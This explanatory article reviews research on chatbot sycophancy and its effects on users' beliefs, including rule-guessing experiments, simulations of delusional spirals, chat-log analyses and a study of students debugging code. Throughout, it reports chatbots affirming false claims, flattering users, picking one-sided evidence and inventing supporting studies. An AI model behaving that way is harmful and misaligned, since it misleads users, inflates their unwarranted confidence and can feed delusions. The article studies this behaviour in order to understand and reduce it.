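# What happens to people's beliefs when a chatbot agrees with their false claims

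## Affirmation, correction and how belief change is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write plausible replies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million by February 2026. When users say something false, chatbots often agree. For several years, researchers have measured how often this happens. Experiments on how this agreement affects users are more recent and less common.

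In an invented example, a user repeats the common misconception that people use only ten percent of their brains and asks how to unlock the rest. An affirming reply would be: "Yes, most of our mental capacity lies dormant, and these five exercises will help you reach it." An evasive reply would be: "The brain is endlessly fascinating, and everyone's works a little differently. What would you like to get better at?" A correcting reply would be: "That's a myth. Brain scans show activity in practically every region over a day, and damage to almost any region does some harm. But sleep and practice do help if you want a better memory."

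Affirmation means a reply that endorses a false claim the user has stated, or builds on it without correcting it. For example, if a user says that people use only ten percent of their brains, a chatbot that lists five exercises for the unused ninety percent has affirmed the claim, even if it never explicitly agrees. Correction means a reply that calls the claim false and gives reasons or evidence.

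Evasion is harder to classify than affirmation or correction, because a user who is never told that the ten percent figure is wrong may take silence for assent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, point out that a neutral-looking reply can implicitly affirm the user's framing if it offers suggestions without questioning that framing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sort replies into seven types, scored from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. They also flag a reply as inappropriate agreement when it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction, so an evasive reply can be flagged as well as an openly affirming one. An experiment that compares an affirming chatbot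 with an evasive one may therefore be comparing explicit with implicit affirmation, and a small difference between them would not show that affirmation is harmless.

### Agreement, praise and invention

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It describes how a model behaves over many conversations, whereas affirmation describes a single reply. A model may also affirm a false claim because it doesn't know the right answer either. To guard against this, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studies only questions that the model answers correctly when the user has expressed no view. This precaution is essential in research on models but matters much less in research on people, because the user sees the same words whatever produced them.

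Agreeing with a user who is right is neither affirmation nor sycophancy, and a friendly tone is not sycophancy either. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term only for cases where support for the user displaces independent judgement, and it exempts politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy. The correcting reply about the brain ends with encouragement, which doesn't weaken the correction.

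Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to write more of what they prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that even light training of this kind raises agreement with false beliefs if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. How much people prefer agreement is less settled, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak and uneven preference for validating replies in three large collections of such comparisons.

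Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for much more than agreement with errors. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the reply addresses the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or by implication. Open agreement with a factual or logical error appeared in 44 of the papers. Carrying on without correcting the error, the form much affirmation would take in practice, appeared in 11. Because the term covers such different behaviours, tests of sycophancy can give opposite results. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give way when users dispute their factual answers, but as the least on a test of how models validate people who ask for personal advice. Of the 106 experts the team surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant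 problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours qualify.

For beliefs, the most important distinction is between agreeing with a claim and praising the person who made it. Vennemeyer and colleagues give an example in which a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model calls the user brilliant and repeats the 5. That reply does both, but a chatbot can also praise someone and then correct the sum, or accept the sum without any praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken each behaviour inside several models while barely changing the other, so a developer who stops a chatbot from flattering users has not necessarily stopped it from agreeing with them. The two behaviours also seem to affect people differently. In an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues, as Ye and colleagues summarise it, validating language mainly made the chat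 more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made attitudes more extreme. If that holds generally, praise is the more noticeable part of a sycophantic reply but has less effect on what the user ends up believing.

Cheng and colleagues study a related case, in which a chatbot affirms the user's conduct in a quarrel. There is usually no fact to check, although many outside readers may agree that the user behaved badly. This evidence therefore bears on false claims only by analogy.

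A chatbot can also plant a falsehood that the user never held. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) distinguish hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), which introduce falsehoods, from sycophancy, which reinforces what the user already believes. Some experiments study only planted falsehoods. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), for example, the chatbot made inaccurate statements, and the researchers studied how it could retract them. Such a study can measure how much people trust a chatbot, but not how agreement strengthens a belief they already hold. In ordinary use, both problems can occur together, because a model that agrees that people use only ten percent of their brains may well invent a neuroscientist to support the claim.

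### Who instructs the chatbot

Much of the evidence comes from chatbots acting under special instructions. In a debunking dialogue, researchers tell the chatbot to argue a participant out of a false belief. In a promoting dialogue, they tell it to argue for the belief, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) call "bunking" in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. A promoting dialogue is a stronger intervention than affirmation because the chatbot is instructed to persuade. The participants also differ, since Costello and colleagues had them name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, whereas the user in the brain example already believes the claim when the conversation starts.

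A default assistant is a chatbot as its maker released it, with no added instruction to agree or disagree, and is the closest of these to what the public uses. Findings from a chatbot instructed to flatter apply to a default assistant only to the extent that the two behave the same way. This has to be measured for each release, because models change.

### Belief rating, confidence and entrenchment

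Reports on this research often conflate three outcomes. The simplest is the belief rating, which is how true a participant says a claim is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Costello and colleagues measure belief change by having participants rate the same claim before and after each conversation.

Confidence is how sure people are of their own answer or opinion, whatever it is, and it needs to be measured separately from belief in a particular claim. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-guessing game, participants typed in a guess at a hidden rule in each of three rounds and rated how likely it was to be right. Someone could abandon one wrong rule for another and finish more confident than before, but a belief rating tied to the original guess would have shown only that they believed the first rule less. Greater confidence is worrying when accuracy doesn't improve, but sometimes both rise. In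 decision tasks set by Conlon and Schwardmann, chatting with an ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence, and it also improved their accuracy where the tasks had right answers.

Some scales combine belief and confidence. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked students to rate twelve statements about a programming task on a slider from −100 (confident that it is false) through 0 (unsure) to 100 (confident that it is true). They flipped signs where necessary so that a positive number always meant a correct belief, then calculated each student's average rating and the number of statements rated on the correct side of zero. If a student's adjusted rating for one statement moves from −20 to −60 and the other eleven stay the same, the average drops by 40/12, or about 3.3 points, but the count doesn't change because the student was already wrong about that statement.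 In the experiment, students' averages were lower after the agreeing chatbot than after a correcting one, but the counts did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that the agreeing chatbot gave students more false beliefs.

Strictly, entrenchment means that a belief has become harder to correct later, but the word is also used much more loosely. In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) describes a rise in the extremity and certainty of political views as "further entrenchment", although neither measure shows whether those views became harder to correct.

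Suppose an affirming chat raises someone's belief rating from 70 to 76. The rise alone doesn't show that the belief has become entrenched, or harder to correct. To test for that, a researcher would have to give the same correction to this person and to a similar person who never received the affirmation, and compare how far their ratings fall. If both ratings fall by 12 points, affirmation has raised the belief without entrenching it. If the unaffirmed person's rating falls by 12 and the affirmed person's by only 3, the belief has become entrenched. Few experiments include this correction step. Costello and colleagues did correct people whose belief a chatbot had just raised, and the ratings fell below their starting level. That is good evidence against stubborn entrenchment, at least when the correction comes straight after the persuasion.

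An older fear is that corrections backfire and leave people believing the falsehood more strongly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) traces this fear to early demonstrations with news articles and notes that large later replications found such reversals to be rare. Corrections generally move people toward the facts, so a chatbot that withholds one usually misses a chance to make the user's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

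Another measure, discernment, is the difference between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. Belief in false claims can fall without people getting any better at telling them from true ones. For example, someone might rate true claims at 70 and false ones at 60 before a chat, then at 50 and 40 afterward. They believe the false claims less, but their discernment is still 10 points.

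### Compared with what

The size of an effect depends on the comparison group. Suppose the person at 70 would still be at 70 after chatting with the bot about something unrelated, at 76 after affirmation, and at 58 after correction. The unrelated chat is the control condition. A control group talks with the chatbot about something else, or not at all, and researchers measure effects against it. The effect of affirmation can correctly be given as 76 − 70 = 6 points against the control or as 76 − 58 = 18 points, three times as large, against correction.

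The 6-point figure measures the harm to someone who would otherwise have left the subject alone. The 18-point figure measures what a user loses when the chatbot agrees with a false claim instead of correcting it, and 12 of those points are the benefit of the missed correction. The 18-point figure seems fairer for a person who went to the chatbot to check a fact. Only the 6-point figure can support the claim that chatbots are making the public more deluded, and a study needs a control condition to measure it.

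Several of the best-known experiments have no untreated control group. Conlon and Schwardmann criticize the work of Cheng and colleagues for this, since it compares a sycophantic chatbot with one designed not to be sycophantic. Bo and colleagues likewise compare an agreeing chatbot with a correcting one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that lays out several perspectives, because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects. This better isolates the effect of affirmation, but laying out several perspectives may itself shift a false belief, so the neutral chatbot is not an untreated control.

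Costello and colleagues also left out a control condition. They reasoned that a simple before-and-after difference should come close to the true effect, because earlier studies with the same method had found practically no change in belief among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. That is reasonable as long as the pattern holds. If answering the questions twice were enough to move our invented person from 70 to 73, half of the apparent 6 points would have nothing to do with affirmation.

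The choice of comparison group can change whether a sycophantic chatbot appears harmful, as well as the size of its measured effect. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned people to no chat, an ordinary chat or a more sycophantic one, and measured whether their decisions moved further in the direction they were already leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot looked harmful compared with the ordinary one, because it pushed decisions back toward those leanings, but it showed no significant effect of that kind compared with no chat. Using a default assistant as the baseline can also make affirmation look harmless, because if the assistant already agrees with most of what users tell it, an extra instruction to agree will change little.

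Three design features help readers judge these experiments. Random assignment means that chance alone decides which chat each participant gets, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them can be attributed to the chats. Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, so readers can check whether they later switched to an outcome with more favorable results. A follow-up asks the same people the same questions days or months later. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a change in belief lasted.

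## A rule-guessing experiment: more confidence, no more truth

Suppose someone is 60% sure of their answer to a yes-or-no question. They ask an adviser who is right 80% of the time and hasn't heard their answer, and the adviser gives the same one. The chance of the adviser agreeing was 80% if the person is right and 20% if they are wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by 4. Those odds rise from 3:2 to 6:1, and the person can now be about 86% sure.

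An adviser who agrees with everybody has a 100% chance of agreeing whether the asker is right or wrong. The agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the asker should stay at 60%. Someone who mistakes this adviser for an independent one will go to 86% anyway, which is 26 points higher than the evidence justifies. If they count three such agreements as three independent opinions, they will reach 99%.

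Most chatbots probably fall somewhere between always agreeing and always giving an honest opinion. An adviser who automatically agrees half the time and gives an honest, 80%-reliable opinion the other half will agree with 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Agreement from this adviser multiplies the odds that the asker is right by only 1.5, which raises a 60% chance to 69%. Disagreement still divides the odds by 4, because the adviser disagrees only when giving an honest opinion. A user who knew how often a chatbot agrees automatically could discount its agreement correctly, but users rarely know this, and automatic agreement looks the same as honest agreement.

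### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

The adviser in these examples gives a verdict, but Batista and Griffiths argue that a chatbot can create the same false confidence through its choice of examples alone. They model the user as a Bayesian, an idealised reasoner who assigns a probability to every hypothesis and revises those probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. The user's one mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples come from the world as it is. The user has no wish to be right and no bias toward confirming evidence.

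The argument starts with some initial data, d₀, which leave the user with a probability p(h | d₀) for each hypothesis h. The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new piece of data, d₁. The user then updates by Bayes' rule, which makes the new belief in each hypothesis proportional to the old belief times how well that hypothesis predicted the data:

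p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and draws d₁ from the true process. Over many rounds, the user's belief settles on the hypothesis that best predicts what that process produces. If the user's hypotheses include the true one, the probability the user assigns to it approaches 1.

A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h\*), as if the user's stated guess were correct. The user doesn't know this and updates exactly as before. Batista and Griffiths average the user's new belief in h over every guess the user might state and every example the chatbot might then give. Bayes' rule divides by the probability the user gave to seeing d₁, and the averaging multiplies by the probability that this chatbot produces d₁. These probabilities are equal because the chatbot is sampling from the user's own beliefs, so they cancel, leaving p(h | d₀), the belief the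 user started with. Across many users, the conversation therefore leaves the average belief in h unchanged.

Suppose a jar holds either 80% red marbles or 80% blue ones. A user thinks it's 70% likely to be mostly red, but it's actually mostly blue. Drawing one red marble would raise the user's belief that the jar is mostly red to 90%, and drawing one blue marble would lower it to 37%. If the chatbot draws from the real jar, blue comes up 80% of the time, and the average belief in mostly red falls from 70% to 48% after a single draw. Suppose instead that the chatbot draws from an imaginary jar of whichever kind the user names, and the user names mostly red 70% of the time. Red then comes up in 62% of draws and blue in 38%, and the average belief in mostly red stays at exactly 70%.

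Individual users' beliefs still change a lot, even though the average doesn't show it. Someone who keeps naming red keeps getting marbles from the imaginary red jar. Five draws typically give four reds and one blue, which is enough to make that person more than 99% sure of something false. Another user who happened to name blue becomes sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons.

The result that average belief does not change depends on users stating each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. Real people presumably tend to state the one they think most likely. If our user always names red, the average belief in red rises from 70% to about 80% after one draw. Under this assumption, the agreeing chatbot moves average belief further toward whatever people already favoured, so the formal result may understate the problem.

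### Three numbers and a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on people by adapting a puzzle that the psychologist P. C. Wason published in 1960. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6, told them the triple obeyed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing their own triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 got it right the first time they announced an answer, though 21 eventually did.

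People in Wason's task mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" might try 8-10-12 and learn that it obeyed the rule, but it would also obey many other rules. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, and it's often sensible. Checking the places where something rare is expected to be is close to the best way to find it. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the actual rule, because then every test comes back positive.

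Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat, choose the number triples instead of letting participants test their own. They recruited 557 people online. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 three times. The chatbot supplied a new triple after each of the first two rounds, so participants had seen only three triples by their final rating. A typical participant finished in about five and a half minutes.

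The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot. If a participant saw 2-4-6 and guessed "increases by 2", the rule-confirming chatbot might reply with 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so the participant would have no reason to reconsider. The rule-disconfirming chatbot might reply with 2-8-14. Those numbers are still even, but they go up by 6, which rules out the guess. The other three versions differed in how much instruction, if any, the researchers gave the chatbot about choosing triples.

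| Version | Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Give even-number triples from a prepared random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Give even-number triples that break the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically; nothing about which triples to give | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Give even-number triples that fit the guess | 8.4% |
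| Default | Run the game; nothing about agreeing or about which triples to give | 5.9% |

People who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule least often. They did slightly worse than people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, although that difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the unmodified chatbot.

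Confidence showed the opposite pattern, rising between the first and last rounds by an average of 9.5 points with the rule-confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the rule-disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 points with random triples. Even among people who never found the rule, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points and the disconfirming one lowered it by 15.8, so success at finding the rule doesn't explain the gap.

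For confidence to fall by an average of 56.8 points, the random-sequence group must have started at an average of at least 57 out of 100, even though they had seen only one triple, which fits countless rules. Participants were overconfident from the start, and most of the 62-point gap between the default and random groups came from the random triples lowering that confidence. The default chatbot raised confidence only a little. Its larger effect was to leave unjustified confidence in place, which is roughly what happens when a chatbot fails to correct a user's false belief.

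Surprisingly, random triples helped participants find the rule more often than triples the chatbot chose to disprove their guess. Batista and Griffiths don't test why, but the example triple suggests a reason. After seeing 2-8-14, someone can replace "increases by 2" with "goes up in equal steps" or "gets bigger", which are both still wrong. A jumbled triple such as 14-4-22 would rule out all three at once. If that is what happened, showing users an unbiased sample of the facts helps more than attacking their current idea. Even so, about 70% of the random-sequence group failed to find the rule, and many of them probably finished the game doubting their guess without knowing the right answer.

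The agreeable version was instructed to make people feel clever, but its users did no worse at finding the rule than users of the default chatbot. This is weak evidence, because each group had roughly a hundred people and only about twelve in one and six in the other found the rule. The result does fit the suggestion, from the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, that praise affects beliefs less than one-sided facts do.

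### How solid the numbers are

The fivefold difference in discovery rates comes from an exploratory comparison, since Batista and Griffiths had preregistered other pairs, but it is the study's most robust result on discovery. The gap is 23.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.2 to 34.0. The preregistered comparison between the default and rule-disconfirming chatbots gives much weaker evidence. Its gap is 8.2 points, which is statistically significant only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for a difference in one direction. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between confirming triples (8.4%) and disconfirming triples (14.1%), though the difference in confidence was very clear.

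Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and rule-confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent, meaning that the difference between their groups fell within a margin the researchers chose. For the rate of discovering the rule, that margin was 11.9 percentage points in either direction, twice the default group's success rate, so the test could miss a difference that matters. Still, the default chatbot gave users no visible advantage over the one instructed to confirm.

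More people also dropped out of the random-sequence group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the rule-confirming group. Perhaps the random triples were frustrating, and those who gave up would have failed. If the random-sequence group's 29.5% success rate leaves out 16% of its members, counting them as failures would lower it to about 25%, still around four times the default group's rate. The effect on confidence is harder to judge because nobody knows what ratings the missing people would have given.

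Batista and Griffiths infer from the similar outcomes that the default chatbot was choosing confirming triples, but their experiment can't show why. They suggest that the model may treat a request for help as a request for verification, that training may have made it more agreeable because users rate agreement highly, or that it may favour examples that keep the conversation consistent. The experiment also covers only one model from one company.

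### From a number game to a false belief

A guess about a hidden rule for even numbers is very different from a belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. The participants had held their guesses for a few seconds, had no stake in them, knew nothing else relevant, and couldn't look anything up. Someone with a factual misconception may have believed it for years and may also have friends, books and search results that contradict it. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that strong existing beliefs could be harder to shift. They also say the effect could be larger on social and political subjects, where developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence.

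The kind of error also differs. "Even numbers increasing by 2" is too narrow, but every sequence that fits it also fits the true rule. The ten percent claim is false, and a chatbot could say so. In the game, giving evidence was separate from giving a verdict, and the measured harm came from showing people true examples but not the informative ones. In ordinary use, a chatbot that affirms a claim often gives a verdict too ("Yes, most of our mental capacity lies dormant"), which the marble and number examples don't capture.

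The game still resembles a common kind of conversation. A user who believes the ten percent claim might ask what supports it, and a chatbot could answer that some stroke patients regain lost abilities and that practice improves memory. Both statements are true, but they are also what we would expect if people use their whole brains, so they shouldn't raise anyone's belief in the claim, just as 8-10-12 shouldn't. A user who takes them for a fair sample of the evidence will become more convinced of the claim. The result seems most relevant to people exploring a half-formed idea and asking for examples, and least relevant to people who ask directly whether something is true.

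Rathje and colleagues also found that people became more confident after short chats about political opinions. But the number puzzle has a known right answer, so in that case we can tell that the extra confidence was undeserved.

### A hundred rounds of agreement

Two new triples make for a short exchange, whereas some people talk with a chatbot for weeks. An experimenter can't ethically spend weeks trying to talk volunteers into a delusion, so Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations on a computer in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated users are equations that update probabilities perfectly, and the simulated chatbot is a rule for choosing replies.

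The simulated user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. In the simulation, they are safe. The user starts each round by voicing an opinion on the claim, with a probability that matches their current belief. The chatbot then receives two pieces of relevant news, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. It passes one on to the user, who updates their belief.

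The two items might be a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. An impartial chatbot picks one of them at random. If the user has just voiced doubts about the flu shot, a sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction or invents a study that did find a link. It does not push a fixed view and will support whichever opinion the user voices next. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user was ever at least 99% sure of the false answer.

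With these settings, each item of news multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% needs twelve more items for the false answer than against it to pass the 99% mark. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of getting that much misleading news is below 1%. Spirals were already significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and they occurred in half of all conversations when every reply was. The news then no longer matters, because users end up certain of whichever opinion they happened to voice early on, which is wrong for half of them.

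To check that agreement was responsible and not just falsehood, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This caused spirals too, but fewer at every setting, because random falsehoods push the user in both directions. When a chatbot chooses falsehoods that agree with the user, they push the user toward the opinion they last stated, which makes them more likely to state it again.

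Where real chatbots fall on this scale of sycophancy is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, citing tests by Fanous and colleagues. But according to Batista and Griffiths, those tests found some kind of sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, while models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The lower figure may be the better guide for someone with a false belief. The simulation still produces extra spirals at that level, though far fewer.

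#### A chatbot that never lies

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing a chatbot from making things up made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them. The chatbot could pass on only true news, but it could choose which item to mention. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate of spirals was again significantly above the impartial baseline.

When a user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot passes on a supporting item 40% of the time. A truthful but fully sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two items is supportive, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The user takes each item for a random pick, so evidence that favours the truth by 60 to 40 appears to favour the falsehood by 64 to 36. The other 36% of the time, both items contradict the user and the chatbot has to pass one on, which is why the truthful version does less damage.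 With more than two items to choose from, it would have to contradict the user less often.

#### A user who has been warned

The other remedy is to tell users that chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how the sycophantic chatbot works but not how often it behaves that way. This user has to use the same replies to estimate both whether the claim is true and how honest the chatbot is.

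The warning helped a great deal, reducing spirals at every setting, and a very sycophantic chatbot became less dangerous than a moderately sycophantic one. When nearly every reply echoes the user's last opinion, the user soon notices and stops giving the replies any weight. The user then stays close to 50% confidence, neither deluded nor informed. But the rate of spirals was still significantly above the impartial baseline when sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. Even an ideal reasoner should give some weight to a chatbot that is honest most of the time, so an unlucky run of flattering replies can still mislead them. The same happens with the half-honest adviser, except that the user must now work out how often the chatbot is honest.

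Warned users spiraled more often with a chatbot that could only tell the truth than with one that could lie, so combining the remedies worked less well than the warning alone. Spirals were still less common than among unwarned users. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions, so users are slower to become suspicious.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well real people could resist. That holds only for people in the same position as the simulated user, which is a bad one. For 100 rounds, the user has no source of news but the chatbot and never asks a friend, checks a website or loses interest. The user also starts with no opinion, and spirals are less common when users begin by leaning toward the truth. But real people are not ideal reasoners, and a warning may help them less than it helps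 the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues point to Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusional conversations with chatbots received wide press coverage. The transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them, but carried on. The simulation shows that agreement alone could produce a spiral in someone who reasons well, but not how often this happens or whether it explains any actual case.

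### What real conversations add

In logs of real conversations, false beliefs and chatbot agreement grow together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users whose logs contained delusional ideas, many of them members of a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' criteria, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed a nearly identical volume of logs from 19 such users to see whose messages predicted whose. Delusional messages from the chatbot helped to predict later ones from the user, even after allowing for what the user had already said. The strongest and most persistent link was between the chatbot's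 own earlier and later messages, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so. Such conversations are a small share of the total. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. In the moderate- and severe-risk conversations that the researchers examined more closely, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and in most of the patterns they identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

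None of these studies has a comparison group, so we can't tell what the same people would have believed if the chatbot had disagreed or if they hadn't used one. A developing delusion might produce both the user's messages and the chatbot's echoes of them, and Mehta and colleagues say their method can't rule out hidden causes of this kind. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so their data can't show how many people receive just as much agreement and come to no harm. Reports from users and their families are also selective. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) collected 185 accounts of harm and identified delusions in 102, with the chatbot validating the belief in 50 of those. They warn that the accounts are unverified and come from people who came forward to report harm, so they don't establish how common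 the problem is or what causes it. We also don't know how much a correction would have helped the people in the logs. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and they modelled only the chatbots' endorsements, leaving refusals and corrections to later research.

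## Novices whose misconceptions went uncorrected

Bo and colleagues had each of their 24 participants work with both an agreeing chatbot and a correcting one, so their experiment, unlike the studies of chat logs, can show what a correction would have achieved. The participants' false beliefs were ordinary technical mistakes, not delusions.

The participants were undergraduates aged 20 to 23. Most had taken an introductory machine learning course, and the group averaged about three out of five on a quiz about the basics. Each student tried to fix two short programs containing deliberate errors. One program predicts whether someone has a high income from details such as occupation and marital status, and the other picks out good wines by their acidity and sulphur dioxide. Students used one chatbot for the first program and the other for the second, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Bo and colleagues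 balanced the order and the pairing of chatbots with programs across students, and didn't tell them that the chatbots differed.

### One planted error

The income program uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 40. The faulty program did not limit the length of the chain, so a tree could keep splitting people into smaller groups until it had more or less memorised the individuals in its training data. Such a tree does badly on new people, a fault known as overfitting. In a sample printout in the paper, apparently from this program, the model found 67% of the high cases in its training data but only 9% in new data. The main fix is to cap the length of the chain.

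One student decided that the model couldn't be overfitting because it had only six features, or pieces of information about each person. That was a reasonable guess, but a decision tree can use the same feature many times, splitting people by whether they are over 40, then over 45, then over 43, so six features can be enough to memorise many people.

Whether a student's idea needed correction or encouragement sometimes depended on the program. Rescaling the features so their values are similar in size makes no difference to a random forest, but it was the most important fix for the wine program.

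### How the chatbots differed

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used a second model that the student never saw. This second model had a list of the planted errors, their repairs and some likely wrong guesses. It read each of the student's messages and wrote a note on what the student seemed to believe and to have misunderstood. The chatbot received the message and the note, but not the list.

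Bo and colleagues didn't instruct the correcting chatbot to correct students, because they found that GPT-4.1 became more corrective once it had a note explicitly listing the student's misconceptions. They told the agreeing chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, to supply code that fitted those beliefs and never to hint at a better answer.

Both chatbots were given notes on the student's misconceptions, which an ordinary assistant would not have. A sample note in the paper describes a student who underrates the imbalance between high and low earners in the data, and it lists two ways to fix the problem. The notes therefore gave the correcting chatbot parts of the answer key. The agreeing chatbot had the same information but was instructed to withhold it. Bo and colleagues accept that comparing the two may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy in real products.

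The researchers wanted the chatbots to differ only when a student was mistaken, and used another model as a blind judge to check this. On 30 questions that contained a misconception, the judge rated the agreeing chatbot more validating 75.6% of the time and the correcting one 7.8%. On 30 open-ended questions, it rated the correcting chatbot more accurate 35.6% of the time and the agreeing one 23.3%, with the rest tied. This gap is not statistically significant, but 30 questions are too few to establish that the chatbots were equally good, so some of the correcting chatbot's advantage may have come from giving slightly better answers in general.

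### Wrong beliefs that stayed put

Students rated the twelve statements about the program before and after each chat, and positive scores again mean correct beliefs. One statement, "The model does not suffer from overfitting", is false for the income program, so a student who put the slider at 60, toward true, would score −60.

| Beliefs before the chat | After the correcting chatbot | After the agreeing chatbot |
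|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Improved (p = .028) | No significant change (p = .77) |
| Unsure | Improved (p = .028) | No significant change (p = .77) |
| Correct | No significant change | No significant change |
| All twelve statements, average score | Improved (p = .001) | No significant change (p = .51) |
| All twelve statements, share correct | Up 9.4 percentage points | Up 4.9 percentage points |

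The last row works out to a net gain of 27 correct beliefs across the whole class with the correcting chatbot and 14 with the agreeing one, so students finished with slightly more correct beliefs even with the agreeing chatbot. The clearest difference was that more wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the correcting chatbot.

Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. "Reinforce" suggests that students came to hold their wrong beliefs more firmly, but the study found no clear evidence of that. It did find good evidence that students missed out on corrections. Suppose a student starts at −60 and would move to −10 after a correction. If the student is still at −60 after talking to an agreeing chatbot, the harm is the missed 50-point correction. If the student moves to −80, the chatbot has also strengthened the error by 20 points.

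Bo and colleagues can't rule out that the agreeing chatbot strengthened students' errors either. They chose a sample of 24 to detect a medium-sized difference, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and would often miss a smaller one. In a study of 557 people, Batista and Griffiths found that confidence rose when a chatbot kept confirming wrong guesses. Bo and colleagues also had no group that worked without a chatbot, and students may learn something just from spending fifteen minutes with a faulty program. If they would have gained 20 correct beliefs by themselves, the 14 they gained with the agreeing chatbot would be a small loss.

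The size of the lost correction is also uncertain. After adjusting for students' earlier scores and other differences, Bo and colleagues estimated a gap of 21.6 points in average score between the chatbots. But their model includes a separate adjustment of 17.2 points in the other direction for heavy chatbot users. Such a model usually means that the gap is 21.6 points for light users and only about 4.4 for heavy users. Fifteen of the 24 students used chatbots every day, so the larger figure may describe a minority of the class.

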